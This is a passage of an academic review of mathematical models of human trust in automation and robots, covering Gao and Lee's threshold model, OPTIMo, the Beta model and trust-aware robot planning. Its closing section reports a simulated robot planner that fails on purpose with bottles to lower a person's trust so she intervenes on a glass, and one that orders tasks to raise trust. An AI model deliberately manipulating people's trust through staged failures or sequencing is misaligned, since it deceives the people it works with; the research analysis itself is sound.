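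An engineer repairs the automation, and its capability returns to 1. The operator switched to manual control when her trust fell below 0.43, but she won't return to automatic control until it rises above 0.97. If she can watch the automation while it is off, her belief rises to 0.63, 0.81 and 0.91 over the next three steps, and she returns on the seventh step after the repair. If she can't watch it, her belief moves back toward its starting point by only a fiftieth of the remaining gap at each step, and she returns after 161 steps.

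The operator who can't watch the automation returns to it after 161 steps whether or not anyone has repaired it, because her belief drifts back towards its initial value of 1. If the automation is still broken, she leaves it about four steps later and starts another long wait. If her initial belief had been 0.95, she would never return, because her trust could not rise above 0.95.

### Automation that an operator can watch while it is off

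Gao and Lee's model treats two kinds of automation differently. An operator can watch the first kind, such as an air traffic controller's radar, without relying on it. She can judge the second kind, such as a photocopier's automatic sorter, only by using it. Automation that gathers information is usually of the first kind, and automation that carries out actions is usually of the second.

Gao and Lee use this distinction to explain conflicting findings about recovery. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust did not fully recover when a pump's automatic control became reliable again. In studies by Riley and by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did not delay using automation once it recovered from failures. When Gao and Lee simulated both kinds of automation, reliance was identical until the automation recovered. After that, operators who could watch the automation returned to using it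 sooner.

Gao and Lee offer this as one possible reason for the discrepancy, but they had no data comparing the two kinds of automation. In the orange juice experiment, each trial started under automatic control, so every operator saw the automation at work, and its capability stayed constant until the trial ended. Gao and Lee therefore coded it as automation that people can always watch, even though it carries out actions. How the experimenter runs the trials thus partly determines whether a pump controller belongs with the radar or the sorter.

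The size and even the direction of the predicted difference depend on b0. The table shows when the operator in the worked example returns to automation she can't watch. If she can watch it, she returns after seven steps in every row.

| b0 | Steps until she returns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 50 | 161 |
| 10 billion | More than 30 billion |

If b0 is 1, an operator who can't observe the automation while in manual control returns to it sooner than one who can, because she forgets what she saw and goes back to her initial belief as soon as she leaves the automation. Such immediate forgetting is psychologically implausible, but the orange juice data provide little evidence against it. Gao and Lee report that a value of 50 improved the fit by 5 per cent in one condition, compared with values of 1 or 10 billion, and made no difference in the other three. They also remark that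 setting b0 to 1 would simplify the model. In those data b0 affected only beliefs about manual control, since operators could always observe the automation. Gao and Lee then used the same value for automation that operators couldn't observe.

An experiment could estimate b0 directly. Operators would run a plant and switch to manual control when the controller fails. For a random half, the display would keep showing what the controller would have done. Within each half, the experimenter would repair the controller for some operators without announcing it. According to the model, the repair should lead operators to return to automatic control only if they have the extra display. Operators without it should stay in manual control equally long whether or not their controller was repaired, and those who trusted the controller most at the start should return first.

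The equations also make Lee and See's feedback loop precise. With Gao and Lee's threshold and no random variation, the small difference between Clara's initial trust (52) and David's (48) would not lead them to behave differently. If both start in manual control and can't watch the automatic controller, neither will try it, because an operator with self-confidence of 50 switches only when trust rises above 77. Operators with initial trust of 30 and 70 would also both stay in manual control, but if two operators started at 76 and 80, the one at 80 would switch immediately and the other would not.

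Li (2023), in *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, found this kind of divergence in an experiment in which 24 people managed a simulated space station's carbon dioxide removal system with help from a conversational agent called Bucky. When Bucky was unreliable, some people's trust stayed steady and other people's fell sharply. Adding questionnaire scores for complacency and the tendency to trust machines to a baseline model raised the share of variance explained only from 40 to 41 per cent. A model that included Bucky's reliability, the number of exposures and their interaction, and let the effect of reliability differ from person to person, explained 84 per cent.

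Li concludes that the divergence comes from the dynamics of the interaction, in which small differences grow as choice, experience and inertia reinforce one another. The winning model doesn't establish this, because it gives each person a separate reaction to reliability, which is itself an individual difference, and has no term for the person's earlier choices. People who differ in how much errors bother them would produce the same result. Participants could also see Bucky's recommendations even when they rejected them, so the loop in Gao and Lee's model would not have deprived anyone of information.

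### What the fit supports

Gao and Lee compared 100 simulated operators with the 24 real ones over 28 trials, looking at how many in each trial used the automation not at all, part of the time or all of the time. The model accounted for 74, 77, 77 and 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions, which combined the two kinds of sound with the two orders of faults. They had used the same data to guide their choice of parameters.

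Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that such figures are weak evidence by themselves. They say a reader also needs to know what results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether those results were ever likely. They knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. When critics offered Kepler's work as a counterexample, Roberts and Pashler answered in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that it was an example of good practice, because it was clear what observations would have contradicted him. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, calls a test strong if the theory might plausibly have failed it.

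Gao and Lee cite this argument and partly meet its requirements. They changed one parameter at a time and reported the model's fit for the condition with informative sounds where the manual fault came first.

| Version of the model | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| Chosen values | 79% |
| Belief follows capability at once (b1 = 1) | 80% |
| Belief hardly responds to capability (b1 = 100) | 35% |
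| Trust follows belief at once (s = 1) | 77% |
| Trust ignores belief (s = 0) | 38% |
| No random variation | 48% |
| Much more random variation (σ² = 1) | 65% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| Strong initial bias towards manual control | 75% |
| Strong initial bias towards automation | 29% |

The threshold affects the model's behavior most. Without one, simulated operators switch back and forth within a trial, which real operators seldom did, and if it is very high, they never change their first decision. The data do count against partial use of automation, a plausible alternative that the linear model allows. But Gao and Lee knew that operators' use of automation was all-or-nothing when they chose the threshold, and other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Operators might find switching a nuisance, or decide only once, at the start of each trial.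 The data don't support a threshold on the gap between trust and self-confidence over these explanations.

The data also support the claim that operators respond to how well each mode works. The model's fit falls by more than half when belief barely changes or when trust doesn't depend on it. The strong bias towards automation also fits poorly, for a related reason. Gao and Lee represented it as a low initial belief in one's manual skill, and operators who never try manual control can't discover that they are good at it.

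The data give almost no support for trust as a separate step. When s is 1, trust equals the operator's current belief plus random variation, and the fit drops only from 79 to 77 per cent. That difference could easily be chance, because this condition had six operators and one person's choice on one trial shifts the observed percentages by about 17 points. The data therefore fit operators who act on what they expect from the machine about as well as operators who act on a slower attitude called trust.

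The result does not rule out inertia in general. With s at 1, belief still lags behind capability and the threshold still delays the switch. Perfect information (b1 = 1) still leaves the lag in trust. Removing both lags together, while keeping the threshold, would show whether either lag is needed to fit the plant data. It would also be useful to compare the model with one in which the operator always uses whichever mode works better at the time. That simpler model would need no psychological assumptions, and it might fit well because Gao and Lee's model already receives the experimenters' schedule of faults as an input.

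Without random variation, all 100 simulated operators are identical and switch at the same moment. Because real operators switch at different moments, the model's fit falls to 48 per cent. The random variation therefore represents differences between people, which might actually come from skill, attitudes or attention.

Trust ratings check the psychological terms more directly. In the same condition, the model's trust correlated at 0.90 with the average rating, and its self-confidence at 0.86. With meaningless noise and the manual fault first, the correlation for self-confidence was only 0.47. Gao and Lee attribute much of this low correlation to one participant, whose self-confidence collapsed when the fault began. When the automation failed first, the correlations were 0.73 for trust and 0.82 for self-confidence. But any model in which faults lower trust would correlate with the ratings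 to some degree, because correlation only measures whether the two curves rise and fall together.

### A later threshold model and unseen data

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tested a threshold model on held-out data. Sixteen people drove a simulated car past construction zones and could switch its automation on or off. The automation never made a mistake, although the drivers didn't know that. In the model, trust, perceived risk and workload each change with a lag. A driver uses the automation if her trust or workload is above a personal threshold, or if her perceived risk is below a personal threshold. The model has 12 parameters for each driver and does not include self-confidence.

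When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to each driver's whole record, it matched second-by-second use of the automation more than 80 per cent of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. This result makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because for three of those 13, no predicted state ever crossed a threshold, so the model predicted that the driver would never change modes.

For the seven drivers whose ratings and use the model had both matched well, they then set the parameters from the first half of the drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent for four of them, and for one of these the model predicted all three takeovers. For the other three it was 67, 41 and 36 per cent. The last driver's whole record had given a fit of 84 per cent, yet the prediction for her was less accurate than choosing between the two modes at random, which would be right about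 half the time. The test was also easy, because the person, car and route stayed the same and it included only drivers who suited the model.

### Writing a theory as equations

Guest and Martin (2021), in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, argue that psychologists too often go straight from a loosely worded idea to a hypothesis and an experiment. They want three explicit steps before the hypothesis: a theory, a specification that states it formally, and an implementation that runs as code. If the code or data produce unexpected results, the researcher should revise one of these earlier steps rather than make up a new hypothesis to match the results.

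Guest and Martin give the example of a pizzeria that offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. Many people think the pair is more food. Everyone learns the formula for the area of a circle at school, but people compare the number of pizzas instead of using it. The pair has an area of 226 square inches and the single pizza 254. Guest and Martin use this to argue that people can agree on a theory and still be wrong about what it implies until somebody does the calculation.

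Gao and Lee's model shows how writing a theory as equations can expose a gap in it. Lee and See's diagram doesn't specify what happens to an operator's belief about a machine after she stops using it, and this omission is easy to miss. An equation for belief can't be used to calculate the next value until the modeler specifies this. Because Gao and Lee wrote down their assumption, anyone can work out that the operator in their model eventually returns to a machine that is still broken.

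Having to choose doesn't help researchers choose correctly, though. Robinson (2025) points out that most of the assumptions needed to test a theory do not follow from the theory. Lee and See could reject the drift back to the initial belief without changing their diagram. If the experiment with the repaired controller contradicted Gao and Lee's model, it would refute their choice of equation and perhaps nothing else. Guest and Martin accept that many implementations can be consistent with one theory. They also concede that their pizza model ignores people who prefer crust or want something easy to share.

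Publishing the equations also helps readers catch mistakes, which would be harder to check for in a purely verbal theory. Gao and Lee give the threshold as 1.9 × √(2σ²) = 0.27, with σ² at 0.1. But a σ² of 0.1 gives 0.85, which would keep nearly everyone in their first mode. The threshold is 0.27 if σ² is 0.01, so they probably printed the standard deviation in place of the variance, an error that is harmless once noticed.

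A more serious error appears in the 2023 review by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, who criticise earlier models for using terms that nobody can measure. They propose measurable ones and offer this formula as an example of trust over hours or days:

trust = average relative risk × reliance × p

Relative risk is the automation's failure rate divided by the operator's failure rate. Reliance is the share of time she has used the automation. The last term, p, is the share of her lost points that she lost while the automation was on, so a larger p means worse performance.

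Suppose an operator does ten tasks by hand and ten with the automation, spends equal time on each, and loses one point for every failed task. She fails four of the tasks she does by hand.

| Tasks the automation fails | Relative risk | p | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 6 of 10 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

In the formula, trust rises as the automation gets worse and is zero when the automation is flawless. This isn't a printing error, because Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also write that trust is large when reliance is high, the relative risk of the automation is high and its performance is bad. Earlier in the article, however, they write more sensibly that a relative risk below 1 could predispose an operator to use the automation.

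They published the formula, its translation into words and a contrary statement in the same article. In Guest and Martin's terms, they had a specification but hadn't checked what it implied. Three rows of arithmetic are enough to expose the problem if someone compares the results with what the theory was supposed to mean.

Dividing by relative risk and replacing p with 1 − p corrects the direction, giving trust of 0.67 when the automation fails two tasks and 0.13 when it fails six. The corrected formula still multiplies by reliance, however, so the driver who trusts her navigation app completely but leaves it off on her way to work would get a score of zero.

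## Estimating trust during a task: OPTIMo and the Beta model

Gao and Lee's model requires the experimenters' schedule of faults as an input, and Lee and Moray collected a trust rating after every trial. A robot that works with people outside a laboratory usually has neither. It could ask for ratings, but this would interrupt the task and miss changes in trust between questions. A running estimate would cover the time between ratings. A car could use one, for example, to request a takeover earlier from a driver who seems to trust it too much.

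Trust can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from things the machine can record. OPTIMo, published by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek in 2015, infers trust from the robot's performance and the person's reactions to it. The Beta model, published in 2020, uses the robot's record of successes and failures, plus occasional trust ratings from the person.

### How OPTIMo works backwards from behaviour

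*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) tested OPTIMo with 21 people who supervised a simulated drone. The drone followed boundaries on the ground, such as a coastline or a forest path, and the supervisor could take over the steering whenever it strayed. Every 5 to 10 seconds, a gamepad vibrated to prompt supervisors to press a button showing whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. They also rated their trust on a scale after each of ten sessions.

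OPTIMo divides the task into short windows, for example of three seconds. It assigns a probability to each of 300 levels of trust between 0 and 1, and updates these probabilities in two steps. The first step shifts them according to the robot's performance, which the robot estimates from how often its tracking algorithm fails to produce a command:

expected trust = previous trust + b + p × performance + d × (performance − previous performance)

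Performance ranges from 0 (constant failure) to 1 (no failures). For one supervisor, the fitted values were −0.0089 for b, 0.0153 for p and 0.0029 for d. Her trust therefore rises by 0.0064 in each window while the robot keeps working. It falls by 0.0118 when the robot first fails and by 0.0089 in each further window until the robot recovers.

The second step compares each level of trust with what the supervisor did. An invented case with only three levels shows the calculation.

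| Level of trust | Probability before | Chance of a takeover at this level | Probability after a takeover | Probability after no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 90% | 47% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 39% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 10% | 13% | 73% |
| Average trust | 0.59 | | 0.40 | 0.71 |

To update the probabilities after a takeover, we multiply each starting probability by the chance of a takeover at that trust level. This gives 0.18, 0.15 and 0.05, which we divide by their sum (0.38) so that they add up to 1. Leaving the controls alone is also evidence, and it raises the trust estimate from 0.59 to 0.71.

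Some takeovers have nothing to do with trust. If the supervisor steers the drone towards a different road because the task has changed, OPTIMo treats a takeover as likely at almost any level of trust, so the estimate hardly moves. Button presses shift the estimate as takeovers do, but OPTIMo allows for accidental presses, which several participants reported. A rating narrows the estimate to levels near the reported one.

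The supervisor with the fitted values above would almost certainly take over if their trust stayed at 0.80, but would be very unlikely to if it stayed at 0.90. This resembles the threshold in Gao and Lee's model. But OPTIMo has ten parameters for each person, and five sessions may be too few to distinguish a real threshold from an artifact of fitting.

With this supervisor's values, the first step also keeps raising estimated trust towards the maximum while performance stays above 58 per cent, and keeps lowering it while performance stays below. Only takeovers, button presses and ratings can hold the estimate between the extremes.

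Xu fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and predicted the ratings for the last five. With trust on a scale from 0 to 1, OPTIMo's root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with one window per session. When Xu fitted Lee and Moray's time-series model to each person separately, its error was 0.27 or 0.32, depending on its inputs. Five ratings per person are too few to estimate several coefficients. A single version fitted to everyone did nearly as well as OPTIMo, with an error of 0.14, but it also used a measure of the drone's performance that a robot would not normally have during a task.

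A much cruder method, a running total of the button presses, was also competitive. It correlated significantly with the ratings of 38 per cent of the participants, compared with 33 per cent for OPTIMo. Much of OPTIMo's accuracy may therefore come from people reporting changes in their trust every few seconds, an interruption that a running estimate is supposed to avoid. The test was also not completely held out, because Xu set how much trust could vary between windows to the value that gave the best results.

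Takeovers are an uncertain measure of trust even in this experiment. When participants supervised the same routes a second time, their trust ratings changed significantly, but their rate of takeovers did not.

### A tally of successes and failures

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) designed the Beta model around three patterns from earlier experiments. Present trust depends on previous trust, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilises as a person gains experience with the same machine.

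The model borrows from a standard problem in statistics. Someone wants to estimate a machine's unknown success rate, r, from its record. A Beta distribution describes how plausible she finds each value of r, with a curve proportional to:

r^(α − 1) × (1 − r)^(β − 1)

A large α puts more weight on high success rates, and a large β on low ones. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies the curve by the probability of what she has just seen. That probability is r for a success, which raises the exponent of r by 1, and 1 − r for a failure, which raises the exponent of 1 − r by 1. She can therefore update the whole curve by adding 1 to α after a success or to β after a failure. The average of the distribution is α / (α + β).

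Guo and Yang make two changes to turn this into a model of trust. The distribution describes the person's trust instead of the machine's success rate, and an event can add more or less than 1. A success adds a success weight to α, a failure adds a failure weight to β, and the prediction is:

trust = α / (α + β)

The model's only parameters are the starting values of α and β and the two weights. The table uses starting values of α = 4 and β = 1, with a weight of 1 for successes and 2 for failures.

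| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Four successes | 8 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Four more successes | 12 | 3 | 0.80 |
| A second failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |

Trust takes eight successes to recover from the first failure. The second failure lowers trust by only 0.09, compared with 0.23 for the first, because the person now has more evidence about the machine. Recovery still takes eight successes, since each success also raises trust by less.

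When trust is high, a failure changes it more than a success does, even if both have the same weight. From the same start with both weights at 1, a success adds 0.03 and a failure removes 0.13. When trust is low, a success can change it more than a failure does, even if failures have double weight. With α = 1 and β = 4, a success then adds 0.13 and a failure removes only 0.06. An experiment in which trusting people react more to failures than to successes therefore doesn't establish that they give failures more weight, because their high initial trust could produce the same result.

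If the machine's success rate stays at r, trust settles at:

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With the weights in the table, trust settles at 0.82 for a machine that works 90 per cent of the time and at 0.54 for one that works 70 per cent of the time. If trust and success rates had a common scale, this person would undertrust both machines however long she used them. By contrast, Gao and Lee's simulated operators become well calibrated if they can keep watching the automation.

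The width of the distribution represents the expected scatter of a person's ratings around the prediction. Multiplying all four parameters by 10 reduces this scatter without changing any predicted level of trust. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) argues that a robot's estimate should include uncertainty because people's own judgements of trustworthiness probably do. It also criticises dynamic Bayesian networks, the class of models that includes OPTIMo, for lacking a mathematical account of how trust stabilises.

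### When the tally misleads

In the Beta model, old events count as much as new ones. Suppose that after the start shown in the table, a machine succeeds 100 times in a row and then breaks for good. Trust is 0.99 when the machine breaks, and it falls below 0.50 only after 52 consecutive failures. Under the invented 30 per cent rule, it does so after two. Guo and Yang state that they assume the machine's ability is constant, so they do not claim to cover this case. But a designer would most want to know whether the person still trusts the machine when it suddenly breaks down.

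The model also assumes that each task either succeeds or fails and that the person finds out at once. A missed threat and a false alarm add the same amount to β, though one may be far more serious. For some kinds of advice, it takes days to learn whether it was right. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, present a ten-predictor model that focuses on this delayed feedback. Their data come from 53 people who received AI recommendations in visual search trials spread over several weeks.

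The Beta model's equations do not include risk, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that neither OPTIMo nor the experiment used to validate it took risk into account. Jeevanandam and Jain's driving experiment suggests that this omission matters. Their automated car never made a mistake, so an estimate of trust based on its performance alone could only have risen. In the fitted models, however, trust fell on average in construction zones, where perceived risk and workload rose.

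### Three models on the same ratings

Guo and Yang compared their model with OPTIMo and the time-series model on data from an earlier experiment. Each of 39 participants steered four simulated drones and checked images for threats, helped by automatic alerts that were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. Participants could see only the steering display or the image display at any time, so they had to decide when to leave the steering and check an image. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

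The researchers left out one person at a time and used the other 38 to estimate which parameter values were common. They then fitted the model to the remaining person's first 10 ratings and every tenth rating after that, a total of 18 by the last prediction. Each prediction used only earlier ratings, so the model was tested on ratings it had not been fitted to, but the task stayed the same and the person's last known rating was never more than ten trials old.

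| Model | Average error | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| Time-series model | 0.101 | 0.052 |
| OPTIMo | 0.139 | 0.080 |

The Beta model's advantage over both other models was statistically significant, which is good evidence that a rule in which trust changes less as experience accumulates suits this task better than a linear rule. It is weaker evidence against OPTIMo as a whole, because Guo and Yang gave the other models no information about the task except the robot's performance, so OPTIMo lacked the takeovers it was designed to learn from. In Xu's test, where OPTIMo had takeovers and button presses, it did better than the time-series model in most comparisons. Together, the two tests suggest that OPTIMo's strength is its use of people's reactions and that its equation for how performance changes trust is a weak point, though the tasks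 also differed.

Guo and Yang don't report the error for the simplest alternative, which is to repeat a person's last rating until the next one arrives. This might predict well, since most participants' trust settled after the early trials. The results for different amounts of data also suggest that the model's accuracy depends largely on recent ratings. The error was 0.085 with one rating every 25 trials and 0.059 with one every two trials. Extending the initial run of ratings from 10 to 40 lowered the error only from 0.072 to 0.068, and part of that reduction may come from no longer predicting the early trials, when trust was unsettled.

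The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model, "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. One of the two measures they used for sorting was the model's prediction error, so the first group is defined partly by how well the model fits, and its name is not evidence that its members reason by Bayes' rule. Most participants also gave failures more weight than successes, which a statistician estimating a success rate would not do.

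### Groups of people and states besides trust

Fitting a separate model to each person requires many ratings, while a single model for everyone does not capture real differences between people. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tried a compromise. They asked 51 people to supervise simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants chose how far the robots spread out, trading speed against the chance of detecting someone, and reported changes in their trust in steps of five points. The researchers fitted their models to the first session and tested them on the second.

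Their switched linear model uses one simple equation with two sets of values:

new trust = a × old trust + b × performance + c

Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far. One set of values for a, b and c applies when the recent rate is below the average and the other when it isn't, so trust can fall faster than it rises. Extra rules stop trust from going past the ends of the scale. Adding trust from two steps back made little difference to the predictions for any participant, much as Lee and Moray had found in the pasteurisation plant.

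Williams and colleagues grouped participants by the two values of a. They called 33 per cent "pessimistic" (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it), 8 per cent "optimistic" (the reverse) and 59 per cent "ambivalent". Even in the ambivalent group, b was almost three times as large for performance below the average as for performance above it. The optimistic group had only about four members, so a larger study is needed to confirm that it exists.

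For the pessimists and optimists, the largest error for any one person in the test session was lower with the group's model than with individual models. Williams and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since people reacted slightly differently in the two sessions. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the success of Xu's pooled time-series model. But if each group's figure covers only its own members, the comparison favours the group models, because the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51.

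In Jeevanandam and Jain's individual models, trust, perceived risk and workload each follow an equation of the same form, with road complexity in place of the machine's performance. Trust changed most slowly and perceived risk fastest. Here too, one person's data could be too limited to fit a model well. One driver reported the same workload throughout the first half of the drive, so the model could not learn what changed it and missed the changes in the second half.

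An estimate of trust may reveal little by itself about whether a driver will use the automation, because drivers have different thresholds for reliance. A driver whose trust is 0.5 and whose threshold is 0.4 uses the automation. Another whose trust is 0.6 and whose threshold is 0.7 does not, unless low perceived risk or a high workload leads her to use it. A system that compared only their trust would wrongly predict that the second driver is more likely to use the automation.

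### Trust in one task and trust in another

OPTIMo, the Beta model and the two models from 2025 all represent a person's trust in a machine as one number. This causes no problems if the machine always does the same job. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to trust when a machine does several jobs.

In separate experiments, 32 people watched a real household robot that picked up objects and moved around a room, and a simulated car that parked and drove through traffic. Each participant rated their trust in the machine's ability to do three tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and then rated the three again. On a seven-point scale, trust in the household robot differed by 0.28 points on average between the task participants had watched and another in the same category, and by 1.78 points between categories,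 such as picking up a cup and moving to the door.

What people saw also changed their trust more for similar tasks than for dissimilar ones. Trust for dissimilar tasks still changed, so people's trust for one task is not entirely independent of their trust for another. Among those who saw the household robot succeed, trust carried over more readily to tasks they considered easier.

Suppose that, in the Beta model, a person starts at α = 4 and β = 1 for every household task and watches the robot pick up ten cups without a failure. If the model keeps one tally for all tasks, trust in the robot to move around the room rises from 0.80 to 0.93. If it keeps a separate tally for each task, that trust stays at 0.80. If each cup counts as a fifth of a success at moving around, it rises to 0.86. Some such fraction fits the findings of Soh and colleagues best, and it would have to depend on how similar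 and how difficult the tasks seem.

Soh and colleagues built three models along these lines. One updates expectations by Bayes' rule, one is a neural network, and the third combines the two. All three use descriptions such as "Pick and place a glass cup" to represent how similar tasks are, so that evidence about one task most affects predictions for similar tasks. The models predicted trust for new people and new tasks better than earlier models that treat trust as one number.

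The experiment may exaggerate the differences because participants sorted the tasks by category and difficulty before rating anything, which drew their attention to the distinctions under test. Participants also rated whether the robot could perform the task successfully, so the results concern expected competence, which is only part of trust as Lee and See define it. Even so, a gap of 1.78 points on a seven-point scale is large enough that a robot using one trust score for all tasks could badly mispredict what people will let it do.

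### Predicting trust and explaining it

A model can predict trust well without describing how trust works. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that psychologists have often assumed that the model closest to the real mental process will also predict best. With limited data, however, a complex model of the real process can fit the noise, and a simpler model that is wrong about the process may predict better. In one of their examples, a regression with 20 weak predictors and 50 people appears to explain 45 per cent of the variance on average but explains only 2 per cent in new data.

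They recommend that psychologists put prediction first for now, and expect this to lead to better explanations eventually. That order makes sense for a system that only has to monitor trust. But in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns against treating the most predictive model as an explanation, because modellers often deliberately make such models unrealistic to prevent overfitting.

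In the switched linear model, for example, both values of b are negative for the pessimistic group. Taken literally, this means that these people trusted the robots less when the robots found survivors faster than usual, which is implausible. More probably, trust drifted over the session for other reasons and the coefficient reflects part of that drift. The pessimistic group's model was nonetheless one of the two group models with a lower maximum error than the individual models.

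Two models can even make identical predictions from different causes. Suppose one operator keeps a tally as in the Beta model, with a weight of 1 for successes and failures alike, but her memory fades, so both counts shrink to 70 per cent before each new event. The total of the two counts settles at 10/3, because 0.7 × 10/3 + 1 = 10/3. From then on, with an outcome of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, her trust follows this equation:

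new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × outcome

This equation is the invented 30 per cent rule, and it also describes a second operator who keeps no tally. She has a feeling about the machine, and each event moves it 30 per cent of the way towards complete trust or complete distrust. No record of successes, failures and ratings, however long, could distinguish the two operators.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the article *Choosing prediction over explanation in psychology* objects that "prediction" can mean either forecasting an outcome from something observed or forecasting what will happen if somebody intervenes. A designer who wants to change someone's trust needs the second kind, which requires a randomised experiment or a correct causal model.

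Showing both operators a log of past runs could reveal the difference between them. Suppose both rate their trust at 0.80 and then read a log of ten earlier runs, eight of them successful. The log matches their ratings, so neither changes hers. Then the machine fails. The operator with the tally has ten more pieces of evidence, so her trust drops only to 0.72. The other operator's trust drops to 0.56, as it would have without the log. A designer who wanted to soften the effect of a rare failure could show the log to the first operator, but would need another remedy for the second.

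## Robots that plan around a person's trust

A robot can use an estimate of a person's trust to decide what to do next. If it expects her to stop it from lifting a wine glass, it can move something cheaper first and let her see it succeed. To plan this way, it has to predict how its actions will change her trust and how her trust will affect her decisions.

### Planning when trust is hidden

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a series of choices. It specifies the possible states of a situation, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each outcome. A planning algorithm looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over the whole series.

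In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden. The planner assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part and updates these probabilities from what it observes, much as OPTIMo infers trust from takeovers. An action that brings little immediate reward may still be worth taking because it gives information about the hidden part or changes it.

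Suppose a robot that never drops anything has to move a bottle and a glass. It earns 1 point for the bottle, 3 for the glass, and nothing for an object that the person takes herself. She lets it move the bottle 80 per cent of the time. She lets it move the glass only 30 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent once she has seen it move the bottle. The expected scores are:

glass first: 0.3 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.7

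bottle first: 0.8 × 1 + (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) × 3 = 2.66

A robot that looked only one step ahead would start with the glass, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.8 × 1.

### The table-clearing robot

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner of this kind for a robot arm that clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or takes the object herself. The state consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust from 1 to 7, which it can't. The rewards are:

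| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes the object | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues collected data from 222 people online. Participants watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene, and answered four of Muir's questions after each object. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other. The researchers fitted a separate linear equation for each outcome, such as the robot dropping the glass. Failures reduced trust more when it was high.

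A second set of equations predicts whether the person intervenes. Her trust determines how likely she thinks the robot is to succeed with each object. If she thinks it has a probability b of succeeding with the glass, letting the robot continue is worth 3b − 9(1 − b) to her. An S-shaped curve converts this value into the probability that she lets it continue.

| Expected chance of success | Lets it take the bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
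|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

The second row is odd because a confident person would be more willing to let the robot take the fragile glass than a bottle. The fitted expectations can differ between objects, but even someone certain of success would take at least 27 per cent of the bottles herself.

The evidence that trust improves these predictions is weak. Chen and colleagues also fitted a version in which people's expectations never change. The version with trust fit better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40, but it has at least three more parameters. Under Akaike's criterion, which is commonly used to compare models, each extra parameter has to improve the log-likelihood by 1, so the gain of 3.03 is barely enough to justify three.

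The researchers then compared the planner with a short-sighted robot that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. Online, 101 people worked with the planning robot and 100 with the short-sighted one. In the laboratory, which used a real robot, ten people worked with each version. Neither robot failed. The planning robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last, and its teams earned significantly more in both experiments. People also intervened less often with the planning robot. Online, they did so 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass. In the laboratory, nobody working with it intervened on the can, and people intervened 71 per cent less often on the glass.

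Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The planning robot did better because it reached for the glass after people had seen it succeed. A fixed rule of starting with the cheapest object would probably have produced much the same behaviour without estimating trust, but the experiments did not test one.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. Letting it continue is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the team does better if the person intervenes. The planner has the robot reach for the glass first, when the person is most likely to stop it.

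The researchers next allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot now starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If she lets it continue, it fails with the bottles to lower her trust, and then reaches for the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes her at least 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass (0.9 / 7.8). At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase might have had to be as much as 38 percentage points.

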